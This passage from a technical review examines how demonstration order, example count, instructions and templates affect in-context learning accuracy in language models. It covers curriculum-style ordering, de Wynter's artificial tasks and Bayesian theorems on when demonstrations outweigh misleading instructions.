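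Llama-3.1-8B is the clear exception. With solutions from the data set, its deviations of 3.6 to 8.1 points are well above the roughly 2 points that random generation could produce. Order clearly mattered for this model, even with 90 demonstrations. It is harder to say whether order mattered more with 90 demonstrations than with 16, since the deviation peaked at 32.

### The prompt as a curriculum

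Chung and colleagues explain their results by comparing a long prompt to a course of study. They believe the model learns a procedure from the worked solutions, and learns best when it can follow each solution and each one leads naturally to the next. A random order jumps abruptly between topics, which they think disrupts learning.

They measure abruptness by turning each demonstration into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. At each demonstration, they compare the step from the previous one with the step to the next:

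```
θᵢ = arccos( (vᵢ · vᵢ₊₁) / (|vᵢ| |vᵢ₊₁|) ),   where vᵢ = eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁
```

Here eᵢ is the vector for demonstration i, and θᵢ is the angle by which the path turns there. Suppose three demonstrations lie on a straight line, at positions 0, 1 and 2. The path never turns in the order 0, 1, 2, but it turns by 180 degrees at position 2 in the order 0, 2, 1. The curvature of the whole prompt is the sum of these angles. Across random orders of 128 demonstrations, curvature and accuracy had a correlation of −0.55, so smoother orders tended to give higher accuracy.

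Their ordering method, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection, looks for a smooth path:

1. Give each pair of demonstrations a cost, which is the distance between them plus an estimate of how sharply the path would turn.
2. Find a cheap round trip through all the demonstrations, using standard shortcuts for the travelling salesman problem.
3. Cut the trip at its longest step to get a list.
4. Repeat this from up to ten starting points and keep the smoothest list.

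This takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor. The largest gain was 5.4 points, for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 demonstrations, but the gain on the same task with 128 demonstrations was 0.2 points.

As a control, the researchers built jagged orders from the same demonstrations. These also kept similar demonstrations close together but turned as sharply as possible. If order matters more in longer prompts, the gap between smooth and jagged orders should widen. Averaging the published results gives these differences in accuracy points:

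| Comparison | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth order minus original order | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Smooth order minus jagged order | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The benefit over the original order grew up to 64 demonstrations and then shrank, while the gap between smooth and jagged orders narrowed throughout. The first result averages only six combinations of model and task and the second only four, apparently with a single run each, so the exact pattern is uncertain. But smooth orders beat jagged ones in all 16 comparisons, which is good evidence that order has some effect, and there is no sign that this effect grows as demonstrations are added.

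The curriculum account also doesn't easily explain why random orders should differ more as prompts get longer. Chung and colleagues point out that a long random order is more likely to contain a sharp jump. But every long random order will contain many such jumps, so the average turn should vary less between orders as prompts get longer.

Another experiment tested whether the models learn procedures from the solutions. The researchers kept every geometry question and answer but replaced all the solutions with a copy of the first one. With 16 demonstrations, this did not reduce accuracy. With 128, it reduced accuracy by 1.3 points in Qwen3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-14B (6 and 12 of 479 problems). The original solutions seem to contribute something, but most of Qwen3-8B's gain from a longer prompt didn't depend on them. Going from 16 to 128 demonstrations raised its accuracy by 9.4 points with the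 original solutions and by 8.1 with the copied one.

### Why stable orders don't imply stable templates

Adding examples stabilises results most clearly on classification tasks with many labels, when the examples are short and randomly ordered. On maths, order still affects some models with around a hundred worked examples, and nobody has yet shown convincingly whether the effect grows or shrinks as more are added.

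Neither finding provides much evidence about the template. Bertsch and colleagues kept the layout the same throughout because Sclar and colleagues had shown that it can affect accuracy. Chung and colleagues and Baek and colleagues also used one prompt format per task. There is little more evidence about the instruction. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), a study of whether one sentence follows from another, mentions that minor rewording had a small but measurable effect, though the study was not designed to measure it.

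We might also expect templates to behave differently from order and choice. Suppose each demonstration pushes the probability of "positive" up or down by a random amount, typically 10 points, and the model's answer reflects the average push. With 100 demonstrations, the pushes mostly cancel, leaving an average of typically about 1 point. This is roughly what happens when someone swaps or shuffles examples in a long prompt. But a template is the same in every demonstration, so if it pushes the probability up by 10 points each time, the average push is still 10 points after 100 demonstrations. Clear evidence about the task might outweigh this constant push, but experiments that only shuffle examples can't show whether it does.

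## Artificial tasks: changing the prompt style with up to 100 examples

Experiments with long prompts usually keep the instruction fixed, so they can't show whether it still matters after dozens of examples. The main exception is *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025), which used up to 100 examples and prompts ranging from a full description of the task to a block of random words. Average accuracy became much more similar across these prompts as the number of examples grew. But this was partly because models learned to answer in the right form, and the study did not report any changes to the template.

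### Tasks that models are unlikely to know

A model trained on millions of reviews has already learned a lot about sentiment, so a few examples may only indicate which task to perform. To find out what models learn from the prompt itself, de Wynter generated data for nine artificial tasks. In parity, the model classifies a string of zeros and ones by whether the number of zeros is even. In reversal, it classifies a string by whether the second half is the first half backwards. The reversal strings consist of unusual symbols such as "gfx", "chtte" and "ltintprk".

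The other tasks involve finding a fixed pattern in a string, tracking a stack of symbols, checking whether a path visits every point of a graph, checking routes through mazes (two tasks), and following purchases from a vending machine (two tasks). Eight of the nine tasks have yes-or-no answers, and the answer to the ninth is the balance left in the vending machine.

The study tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5-MoE, with 1.89 million predictions per model. Most prompt styles appeared with 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 examples. The styles were:

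- Examples only, with no instruction.
- A description of the task. For parity, this states the rule outright.
- A description with program code that generates the data.
- An optimised instruction, which the model itself rewrites using a development set.
- Chain of thought, where each example includes reasoning steps.
- Random words in place of the description, such as "Every zumpus is a shumpus."
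- Chain of thought with random words in both the instruction and the reasoning steps.

Unlike paraphrases, these prompts give the model different amounts of information, so comparing them is a harsher test of whether the instruction matters. If random words work as well as a statement of the rule once there are enough examples, the exact phrasing of that statement probably has little effect on average accuracy by that point.

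### How far the styles converge

The accuracies at each N appear only in plots, but de Wynter also reports each style's average accuracy over all N and the slope of a line fitted to its results. The slopes are apparently gains per step, for instance from 2 examples to 5 or from 50 to 100. One of them is 12.8 points, which as a gain per example would take accuracy past 100% after eight examples. Here are the averages for the four models:

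| Style | Average accuracy | Gain per step, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 43% | 8.3 |
| Description | 53% | 4.4 |
| Description with code | 53% | 4.5 |
| Optimised instruction | 52% | 5.3 |
| Chain of thought | 46% | 3.3 |
| Random words | 40% | 11 |
| Chain of thought with random words | 23% | 1.6 |

The random-words and examples-only prompts have the lowest average accuracy apart from the two chain-of-thought styles, and they improve fastest as examples are added. With two examples, the fitted lines give an accuracy of about 22% for examples alone and 44% for descriptions. With 100 examples, they give about 64% and 66%. These estimates are rough because the real curves may not be straight, but they suggest that a gap of more than 20 points nearly disappears. Chain of thought seems to remain behind, at about 55% with 100 examples.

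Most of this narrowing comes from the two OpenAI models. In Mixtral and Phi-3.5, examples alone did about as well as descriptions on average, so there was little difference to narrow. De Wynter reports convergence as a standard deviation that falls by 2.6 points per step, but describes this mainly as a narrowing between models.

On seven of the nine tasks, the best average result came with 50 or 100 examples. The two vending machine tasks peaked earlier, with 10 and 5 chain-of-thought examples, and the one whose answer is a balance reached only 16%. An experiment that stopped at five examples would have missed most of the improvement on the other seven tasks.

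### Random words instead of an instruction

The random-word prompts began badly, sometimes with zero accuracy. Mixtral needed about five examples to do reasonably well with them, GPT-4o needed ten, and the other models needed more. With a description, every model except Mixtral usually did reasonably well with no examples at all. The table compares the best results on each task, averaged over models:

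| Task | Best ordinary style | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 80% | 80% |
| Pattern matching | 94% | 92% |
| Vending machine, checking a balance | 81% | 78% |
| Maze, completing a path | 77% | 74% |
| Maze, checking a solution | 63% | 54% |
| Reversal | 61% | 51% |
| Stack | 73% | 56% |
| Path through a graph | 89% | 68% |
| Vending machine, computing a balance | 16% | 8% |

The random-word results all use 50 or 100 examples, except the one for paths through a graph, which uses 20. Random words came within 3 points of the best ordinary style on four tasks and fell 8 to 21 points short on the other five. De Wynter counts several of these as matches because they lie within a standard deviation. That test is generous when the deviation is large, and for random words on the graph task it was 20 points.

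The instruction does not explain all of the remaining gap, however. On reversal, the stack task and computing a balance, the best ordinary style was chain of thought, which also adds reasoning steps to the examples. On reversal, the stack task and the graph task, the averages for the best ordinary style leave out Mixtral because those prompts exceeded its token limit.

These results fit *InstructEval*'s earlier finding that a meaningless instruction did almost no harm with six demonstrations, while one that listed a wrong category did lasting harm. "Every zumpus is a shumpus" isn't evidence for any particular task, so the examples have nothing to outweigh. The random words are close to no instruction at all, and the average accuracies of the two styles differ by only about 3 points.

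Random words in the examples themselves were much more harmful. When they replaced the words in the reasoning steps, accuracy averaged 23% and barely improved as N grew, with some exceptions, such as GPT-4o's 63% on parity with 100 examples. But models often failed to produce a readable answer at almost every N, so the low average doesn't show how well they understood the tasks. Still, *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* found something similar: sensitivity persisted if each demonstration had a different wrong symbol. Adding examples can dilute nonsense at the top of the prompt, but each new example adds more nonsense if it is in the examples themselves.

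### Learning the task or learning how to answer

For most styles, the models could generate at most three tokens, so a model that began with "The answer is" would reach that limit before giving a label. Every prompt specified the form of the answer, but a model given only examples had to infer it from them. De Wynter attributes much of the two-example version's poor performance to answers that the program couldn't read.

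When unreadable answers counted as errors, average accuracy in the five main styles (all those without random words) ranged from 43% to 53%. When they were left out, it ranged from 53% to 58%. So about half of the average difference between the best and worst styles came from the form of the answer. This agrees with the evidence from Long and colleagues that examples teach models which answers are allowed and how to write them.

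Another experiment gave GPT-4o examples that all had the same label. With examples alone, its average accuracy was 48%, compared with 47% when the examples had both labels. The gain per step was also nearly the same, at 12.6 and 12.7 points. Examples of only one label are unlikely to teach a model to tell two labels apart, so at least part of the improvement probably came from learning to answer with a bare 0 or 1.

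If every prompt style does little better than guessing, their accuracies will be similar even if the models respond to the prompts in quite different ways. This can't explain everything, because random-word prompts reached 92% on pattern matching, where guessing should be right about half the time. It is a bigger concern on harder tasks, since the best styles reached only 61% on reversal and 63% on checking maze solutions.

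### Fixed examples and familiar inputs

The main experiment used the same examples for every query, but De Wynter also tested GPT-4o with new examples drawn for each call. Average accuracy with descriptions was 59%, only 3 points lower than with the original examples in shuffled order. The average fell from 47% to 29% with examples alone, and from 47% to 30% with random words. A good description apparently made the model much less dependent on which examples it was given.

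One possible reason is that the original examples happened to be unusually helpful. Another is that a model with no useful instruction depends more on the particular examples. Either would make the convergence between styles look stronger in the main experiment than it would be with randomly drawn examples. However, these figures are averages over all N, so they don't show how large the gap between styles was with 100 examples. De Wynter limits the finding of similar accuracies to cases where the examples stay fixed. Reordering the same examples had only a small effect, much as in the classification experiments with long prompts.

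The convergence also depends on the test inputs resembling the examples. To test this, de Wynter changed the probabilities that generated the test strings but left the rule unchanged. In most tasks this made the strings longer, up to about seven times as long in reversal. In parity, the strings stayed about the same length and only the mix of characters changed. Accuracy fell in every main style as the test strings became less like the examples, and adding examples did not fix this. On reversal, the drop remained sharp even at high N.

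Accuracy fell most with chain of thought, by an average of 1.4 points for each increase in the difference between examples and test inputs, compared with 0.4 or 0.5 points for the other main styles. For GPT-4o, the reported standard deviation implies a total loss of roughly 11 points with chain of thought and only a few points with the others. Yet chain of thought had given the best average result on four of the tasks. So the choice of style can still matter after 100 examples if the test inputs differ in kind from the examples.

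### Weighing the claim of insensitivity

In the abstract of *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter claims that accuracy becomes insensitive to prompt style and to the linguistic features of the input as examples are added. The evidence for this is average accuracy, and the study doesn't report how often different styles led to the same answer on individual items. Similar averages could therefore hide much of the sensitivity.

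De Wynter also says the results challenge the view, which the paper attributes to Sclar and colleagues among others, that models are brittle to the order or character of the examples. But Sclar and colleagues kept the choice and order of examples fixed and changed the template, using one to five examples. De Wynter mostly changed the instruction and the reasoning steps. The published sample prompts put a colon after the input and present the examples as alternating user and assistant messages. De Wynter reports no experiments with different field names, capitalization or separators.

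The two sets of results are compatible, because De Wynter's prompt styles also gave very different accuracies with two examples, and nobody knows what FormatSpread would have found with 100. De Wynter still advises researchers to test several prompts, numbers of examples and input distributions. This advice is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the abstract.

All four models date from 2023 or 2024. De Wynter left reasoning models out of the main study because researchers can't control their built-in chain of thought, and expects they would do much better on these tasks. The main study therefore doesn't show whether the differences between prompt styles would fade with fewer examples in such models. Those differences might be small from the start, at least when the prompt describes the rule.

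### When earlier examples point to the wrong task

Random words give a model no particular reason to expect the wrong task, but misleading examples do. *When Context Sticks* tested whether later examples can correct them. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on two kinds of mathematical function. Each example was a pair of input numbers with the function's output:

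```
linear:     y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂
quadratic:  y = (w₁x₁² + w₂x₂²) / √3
```

With weights of 3 and −1, for example, the input (1, 2) gives 1 under the linear function and about −0.58 under the quadratic one. The model had to predict outputs without being told the weights. During training, every sequence contained only one function. In the tests, the model saw up to 20 linear examples, then up to 20 quadratic ones, and had to predict the quadratic function's output for a new input. The researchers ran 1,000 trials for each combination, each with a new batch of functions.

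Without the linear examples, the error was almost zero once the model had seen more than two quadratic ones. It should be, because two examples are normally enough to work out two unknown weights. Putting linear examples first increased the error, and adding more of them generally increased it further. Additional quadratic examples reduced the error again, but after the first few, each one helped less. The same pattern appeared when the quadratic examples came first and the model had to predict a linear function.

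How well the models recovered from the linear examples depended heavily on the order of their training. Models trained on linear functions first and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest, followed by models trained on linear functions first and then on a mixture. Models trained on a random mixture throughout recovered least, and after a long run of linear examples, extra quadratic ones helped them only slightly.

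The models that recovered quickly did much worse when the switch went from quadratic to linear functions, apparently because they had partly forgotten linear functions. Their success with quadratics may therefore reflect a bias toward the functions they were trained on last more than an ability to detect a change of task.

The persistence of the error is less surprising because no training sequence switched functions. Nothing in training taught the models that early examples might be irrelevant to the query, so they may fit one function roughly to all the examples. Language models are trained on plenty of text that changes subject, and may be better at discarding old context. The researchers caution against drawing quantitative conclusions about large pretrained models. The experiment does show that adding correct examples can reduce the effect of misleading context without quickly removing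 it, even in a task where two good examples would otherwise be enough.

### From strings to ordinary language

Artificial tasks test learning from the prompt separately from knowledge of a subject, but performance on them still depends on pretraining. De Wynter ran five of the tasks on a small, untrained Qwen 2 model with random weights. It produced scraps of unrelated text, and its accuracy was zero at every number of examples tested. A trained version got 62% on parity with 20 examples and no instruction. So the models relied on a general ability, acquired in training, to continue patterns.

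In ordinary language, the instruction and the labels also have meanings that a model learned in training, so the instruction could lose its influence after fewer or more examples than it did in these experiments. A model that can already classify film reviews may need only two examples to identify the task, after which the instruction adds little. But familiar words can also suggest a slightly different task. If the instruction is to predict whether a customer would recommend a product, but the labels record whether the customer liked it, most examples will fit both readings, and it may take many to show which one is right.

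The yes-or-no tasks also differ in their label words, which were always 0 or 1, so the results can't show what happens when someone replaces "negative" with "bad". That change alters every example in the prompt, and a model may have strong associations with both words before it processes any examples.

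## Theory: when examples should outweigh the instruction

The Bayesian account of in-context learning treats the instruction and each demonstration as separate pieces of evidence about which task the model should perform, so enough demonstrations should outweigh a misleading instruction. The account also implies exceptions, for example when every demonstration includes its own misleading instruction. It is less clear how well these predictions describe real models, or the effects of layout changes that carry no information about the task.

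### Inferring a hidden task

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that models learn in context by using an ability they gain from predicting coherent documents. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to work out what kind of document it is. Given a list of solved examples, the same ability lets it work out what the examples have in common. The researchers tested this by training models on artificial documents, each governed by a hidden concept. Both transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network) learned in context after this training. They were also sensitive to the order of the examples, and sometimes did better with no examples than with a few.

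The derivation needs only Bayes' rule. Suppose there is a finite set of possible tasks, and the model gives each task t a prior probability π(t) before it processes the prompt. If the parts of the prompt are independent once the task is fixed, then:

```
p(t | prompt) ∝ π(t) × p(i | t) × p(x_query | t) × p(x₁, y₁ | t) × … × p(x_N, y_N | t)
```

Here i is the instruction, and p(i | t) is the probability of that instruction when the task is t. Each pair (xₙ, yₙ) is a demonstration. To compare the right task t* with a wrong task t, divide one expression by the other and take logarithms:

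```
log-odds of t* over t = prior + instruction + query + Σₙ log( p(xₙ, yₙ | t*) / p(xₙ, yₙ | t) )
```

The prior, the instruction and the query each contribute an amount that does not depend on N. The sum has one term for each demonstration, and the average of those terms, the evidence rate, is above zero whenever the two tasks produce different examples. The sum therefore grows roughly in proportion to N, while the instruction's contribution stays fixed.

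The model's answer is then an average of the answers it would give under each task, weighted by p(t | prompt). Once nearly all the weight is on the right task, the instruction can hardly change the answer.

### A misleading instruction and twenty examples

Suppose the labels in a set of restaurant reviews record whether the customer liked the place. A competing task is to predict whether the customer would recommend it. A clear instruction adds 3 to the log-odds of the right task (odds of about 20 to 1), and an instruction that asks about recommending subtracts 3. Most reviews fit both tasks, so each demonstration adds only 0.5. With equal priors and an uninformative query, the probability of the right task is:

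| Demonstrations | Clear instruction | Misleading instruction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.378 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.9997 | 0.881 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.999998 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Six demonstrations offset the misleading instruction, and with twenty it no longer has any effect. De Wynter makes a version of the same argument for why the instruction's influence vanishes.

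The difference in log-odds between the two prompts is 6 in every row. The gap in probability closes only because both prompts' probabilities of the right task approach 1, much as a spread in accuracy shrinks near 100%. Accuracy can stay lower. If a model gets only 70% of the reviews right even when it assigns the right task a probability of 1, its accuracy should approach 70% with either instruction. The account therefore predicts that prompts converge even on hard tasks, where the 100% ceiling on accuracy could not explain the convergence.

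How fast the gap shrinks depends entirely on the evidence rate. At 0.05 per demonstration instead of 0.5, the gap would take 200 demonstrations to fall to 0.001. After five, it would still be about 0.90, so an experiment that stops there and finds no decline doesn't refute the account.

### Why the gap can widen before it closes

A template can also change how much the model learns from each demonstration. A separator that barely marks where one example ends might do this. Suppose the log-odds start at −3 under two templates, and each demonstration adds 0.5 under template A but only 0.1 under template B:

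| Demonstrations | Template A | Template B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

These rates are invented, but they show how studies of the same model could reach opposite conclusions. A study that stopped at ten demonstrations would find that adding examples greatly increases prompt sensitivity, while one that compared 20 with 100 would find that adding examples removes it.

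The gap can also widen when the rates are equal. If two instructions start at log-odds of −2 and −8, and each demonstration adds 0.5, the gap in probability is 0.12 with no demonstrations, 0.91 with ten and 0.12 again with twenty. It widens at first because both prompts start by favouring the wrong task, and one needs fewer demonstrations than the other to favour the right one.

### When every demonstration carries its own misleading instruction

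Now suppose each demonstration comes with a different misleading instruction, which subtracts 0.6 from the log-odds of the right task. The demonstration itself still adds 0.5, so the net effect is −0.1, and each added example moves the model toward the wrong task even though the example is correct. If the model starts with no preference, the probability of the right task falls from 0.50 to 0.27 after ten demonstrations and to 0.007 after fifty.

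If each instruction subtracts 0.4 instead, the net effect is +0.1, and the probability rises to 0.993 after fifty demonstrations. The gap in probability between these two prompts grows from zero to almost 1. But if one prompt's instructions subtract 0.6 and another's subtract 0.8, the model settles on the wrong task with both. Its answers then barely depend on the prompt, so it would score as robust on a measure of agreement.

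If only a fraction ρ of the demonstrations carry a misleading instruction, and it lowers the contribution of each of those by 0.6, the average demonstration adds 0.5 − 0.6ρ. This average is positive as long as fewer than five-sixths of the demonstrations are misleading.

### What the March 2026 theorems prove

Tong, Zeng and Zhang developed this reasoning into theorems in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, which came out in March 2026. They use "instruction" broadly enough to include a plus sign between two numbers, and distinguish six prompt formats:

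| Format | Instruction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one correct instruction at the top | a request to add, then 1, 2 → 3 |
| 2 | one wrong instruction at the top, or none | a request to subtract, then 1, 2 → 3 |
| 3 | the same correct instruction in every example | 1 + 2 → 3; 4 + 5 → 9 |
| 4 | the same wrong instruction in every example | 1 − 2 → 3; 4 − 5 → 9 |
| 5 | a different correct instruction in each example | 1 + 2 → 3; sum(4, 5) → 9 |
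| 6 | a different wrong instruction in each example | 1 − 2 → 3; product(4, 5) → 9 |

The theorems rest on these assumptions:

- There are finitely many tasks, and each has a prior probability above zero.
- Any two tasks produce examples with different distributions, so the evidence rate is positive.
- A small change to the numbers that represent an instruction can change its log-probability under a task only by a limited amount.
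- Ideal training produces the Bayesian predictor.
- In formats 1 to 5, the instruction enters the calculation once, however often it appears in the prompt.

Under these assumptions, the error in formats 1 to 5 shrinks exponentially once N is large enough:

```
| p(y | prompt) − p(y | x_query, t*) | ≤ β e^(−αN)
```

The left side is the difference between the probability of an answer given the whole prompt and its probability if the task were known. The constant β accounts for the prior, the query and the instruction. The exponent α is half the evidence rate against the most confusable wrong task, to allow for an unlucky draw of examples. Switching from one instruction to another can therefore change the answer's probability by at most 2βe^(−αN).

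Such a bound can lie far above the true value. In the restaurant example, β ≈ 20 for the misleading instruction and α = 0.25. With ten demonstrations the bound is 1.6, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. With twenty it is 0.14, while the actual error is 0.0009.

For format 6, the March paper gives a bound of this form:

```
| p(y | prompt) − p(y | x_query, t*) | ≤ C × (β e^(−αN) + ε)
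```

The term ε does not shrink as N grows. Tong and colleagues describe this as a failure of convergence that explains why sensitivity can persist. But an upper bound only limits how large the error can be, and doesn't show that the error is large.

The full proof weakens the result further. It approximates the predictor with a polynomial, and the researchers show that no choice of polynomial keeps the bound small as N increases. The bound grows without limit, but the quantity it bounds can never exceed 1, so for large N it rules nothing out. The theorem shows that this method of proof can't guarantee convergence in format 6, and leaves open whether sensitivity persists.

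### The October 2026 revision

The same three researchers reworked the theory in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (October 2026). It distinguishes supported from unsupported instructions, rather than correct from wrong ones. An instruction is supported if it has a probability above zero of appearing with the intended task in the training data. In Indian English, for example, "revert" can mean "reply". If a model's training data paired the word only with undoing a change, "revert" is unsupported for writing replies, even though the user has used it correctly.

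Bayes' rule breaks down when p(i | t*) is zero, because the right task then has zero probability whatever the demonstrations show and no matter how many there are. A real model still produces an answer, so the researchers need to replace the infinite penalty with a finite one. They draw a straight line from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one in the space of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. They then extend the log-odds smoothly along that line.

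For a single shared instruction, the resulting penalty doesn't depend on N, so the demonstrations eventually outweigh it. The extension uses elaborate mathematics, but the researchers acknowledge that any fixed, finite penalty would give the same exponential decline. The conclusion comes from assuming that the penalty is finite and that the prompt incurs it only once.

The October version also separates the actual model, M, from the ideal Bayesian predictor in its main theorems:

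```
| M(y | prompt) − p(y | x_query, t*) | ≤ β e^(−αN) + ε_M
```

A corollary in the March paper already had a similar term, ε_M, for the model's departure from the Bayesian predictor, which may come from limited training or from the way the network processes text. The theory does not imply that ε_M shrinks as the number of demonstrations, N, grows. For an unsupported instruction, ε_M can depend on both the instruction and N.

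The biggest change is that when instructions vary, familiar paraphrases now count as extra evidence. If each paraphrase adds 0.2 to the log-odds and its demonstration adds 0.5, the total rises by 0.7 with each demonstration. This fits Weber and colleagues' finding that mixing instructions across the demonstrations did no harm.

The March paper claimed that convergence fails in general when unsupported instructions vary. The October paper makes the weaker claim that convergence depends on whether the average pressure from the instructions is smaller than the evidence rate, as in the 0.4 and 0.6 examples. The new result is also better supported, because it gives the actual limit instead of an upper bound. With two tasks and enough pressure, the probability that the extended Bayesian predictor assigns to the wrong task approaches 1.

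A seventh format covers prompts in which only some of the instructions are faulty, such as records where the field name "sentiment" is occasionally misspelled. Enough examples can outweigh a fixed number of typos, just as they can outweigh a single bad instruction. If typos appear in a constant share of the records, their harm grows with N, and every new example helps less than it would without them.

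### Addition with the wrong symbol

Both papers report the same basic experiment with Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model with 235 billion parameters. The task was three-digit addition, with one fixed problem as the query and 1 to 50 demonstrations. The demonstrations always gave correct sums, but the symbol between the numbers differed across three versions. The first used only plus signs, the second used only multiplication signs, and the third used a multiplication, division or minus sign chosen at random for each demonstration.

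With plus signs, the measure of sensitivity stayed near zero. With multiplication signs it began high and gradually fell. With varying wrong symbols, it remained high or irregular even after many demonstrations. This is the pattern the theory predicts for one shared misleading instruction and for many conflicting ones. (The March paper labels the version with multiplication signs as format 5, but by its own definitions it is format 4. The experiment therefore didn't test varied correct instructions.)

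The papers describe the measurement differently. The main text of the March paper reports the gradient of the model's output scores with respect to the instruction tokens, meaning how fast the scores would change if those tokens' embeddings changed slightly. The October paper reports how much the log-probability of each correct digit changes as N changes. The March paper's appendix also describes changes in log-probability.

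The gradient measures sensitivity to the instruction at a given N, which is what the theorems are about, whereas the change from one N to the next measures the effect of adding a demonstration and whatever symbol it carries. A model stuck at 10% confidence would show no change and look stable, even though a plus sign might have raised its confidence to 99%.

The confidence curves in the appendices are easier to interpret. The model's confidence in the correct digits recovered as demonstrations accumulated if the wrong symbol was always the same, but stayed low and unstable if the symbol varied. A smaller, 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed the same pattern. This is decent evidence that inconsistent misleading symbols do lasting harm, though all of it comes from a single sum whose answer is 1345.

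It is less clear that the Bayesian account explains the harm. The product of two three-digit numbers is at least 10,000, so one demonstration with an answer of 1,200 almost rules out multiplication. In a simpler test in the October paper, with only 17 possible answers and 5% of answers wrong, each informative example raised the log-odds by 5.4. An example with three-digit numbers should raise them by even more. A Bayesian predictor choosing between ordinary addition and multiplication should recover after a demonstration or two, unless it gives the symbol enormous weight. The model recovered slowly, which suggests that it was doing something else, and the instability with varying symbols may be a failure to combine the evidence properly.

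### How closely real models follow Bayes' rule

If a model performed exact Bayesian inference, the order of the demonstrations would not affect its predictions, because the formula above multiplies their probabilities and the product is the same in any order. However, experiments with short prompts find substantial order sensitivity.

Another check is the martingale property. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the next label is positive. If it samples that label, adds it to the prompt and predicts the label after that, its new predictions should still average 70%. *AutoElicit* (2024), a study of language models as a source of prior beliefs for statistical models, cites evidence from other researchers that language models violate this property. It tests whether a model behaves like a Bayesian on each task instead of assuming that it does.

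Real models could still weigh evidence roughly as the account predicts. In one test, reported in both papers by Tong and colleagues, Qwen3 models had to name the sport associated with a country. Some examples pointed clearly to one rule and others fitted several. With eight examples, the largest model got 60% right when they were clear and 20% when they were ambiguous. Increasing the number of examples from two to eight raised accuracy by 18 points with clear examples but lowered it by 6 with ambiguous ones. The clear examples may also have resembled the test answers more closely. In a similar test about people and companies, the same model's accuracy fell from 94% with two clear examples to 85% with eight.

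*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* also compares trained networks with an exact Bayesian predictor. The researchers trained five small transformers to tell addition, subtraction and multiplication apart, using arithmetic on remainders after division by 17. They varied the share of examples that distinguished the three tasks. The table gives the average probability on the wrong tasks for the Bayesian predictor, and the corresponding task error for the transformers:

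| Informative examples | Predictor | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter | Bayesian | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.012 | 0.00000001 |
| a quarter | transformers | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.048 |
| all | Bayesian | 0.041 | 0.0003 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| all | transformers | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.014 | 0.003 |

The transformers learned faster when more of the examples were informative. But they learned much more slowly than the Bayesian predictor, even though the researchers had trained them specifically for this problem. When every example was informative, their error was about 0.003 at both 32 and 64 demonstrations, so it had almost stopped falling.

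The remaining error can depend on the instruction. In a related experiment, the researchers gave small transformers instructions at increasing distances from those used in training. A distance of 1 is the typical separation between two familiar instructions. They recorded the largest difference between the transformer's probability for any answer and the reference predictor's, averaged over five networks:

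| Distance from a familiar instruction | N = 1 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The results varied a lot between networks, so the changes from 1 to 64 demonstrations are uncertain. The effect of distance is much clearer. With 64 demonstrations, the difference was more than five times as large for the most distant instruction as for the nearest. If ε_M depends on the wording in this way, two prompts can keep giving different answers even after the Bayesian part of the gap has closed.

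Small departures may be fairly harmless in a pretrained model too. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a series of blends between the embeddings of an instruction to add and those of an instruction to subtract. The log-probability of the correct sum changed 5.6 times as fast in the middle of the series as near the addition end. However, the published figures average over prompts with 1 to 32 demonstrations, so they don't show whether adding demonstrations reduced the sensitivity. Most of the blends also don't correspond to any text a user could type.

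### Whether reformatting acts like one instruction or many

Someone who replaces "Review:" with "REVIEW -" normally does so in every demonstration and in the query. That looks like a shared instruction, the case in which the theory predicts that sensitivity fades. Prompts assembled from sources with different layouts are closer to the case of varying instructions. Most template experiments use one layout throughout, so the theory's prediction about conflicting instructions doesn't directly explain the lasting sensitivity they find.

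The prediction for a shared template assumes that a network counts the template's copies only once. Whether a network does this seems to depend on its training. In another experiment in the October paper, the researchers trained small transformers on prompts whose instructions were copies of one draw, separate draws, or a mixture. Only the instructions, not the demonstrations, could help identify the task. Networks trained on copies showed no significant response to the number of distinct instructions, while the other networks responded more strongly when there were more distinct instructions. In the networks trained on the mixture, adding copies of the same instruction had no detectable effect.

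The pattern supports the distinction between copies and separate instructions, but the effects were tiny. Each distinct instruction provided evidence of about 1.3 in log-odds, so replacing one instruction to add with one to subtract should have shifted the log-odds by about 2.6. The fitted shifts were between 0.0003 and 0.0012. These networks barely added up the evidence from separate instructions, so their results are weak evidence that large language models count copies correctly.

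If a model counts every copy, a shared template can do as much harm as many conflicting instructions. A misleading symbol that subtracts 0.6 each time it appears would outweigh demonstrations that each add 0.5, however consistently the prompt used it. Qwen3-235B-A22B recovered when the prompt used multiplication signs throughout, which suggests that this didn't happen there, but that result covers only one kind of template, a symbol in a sum.

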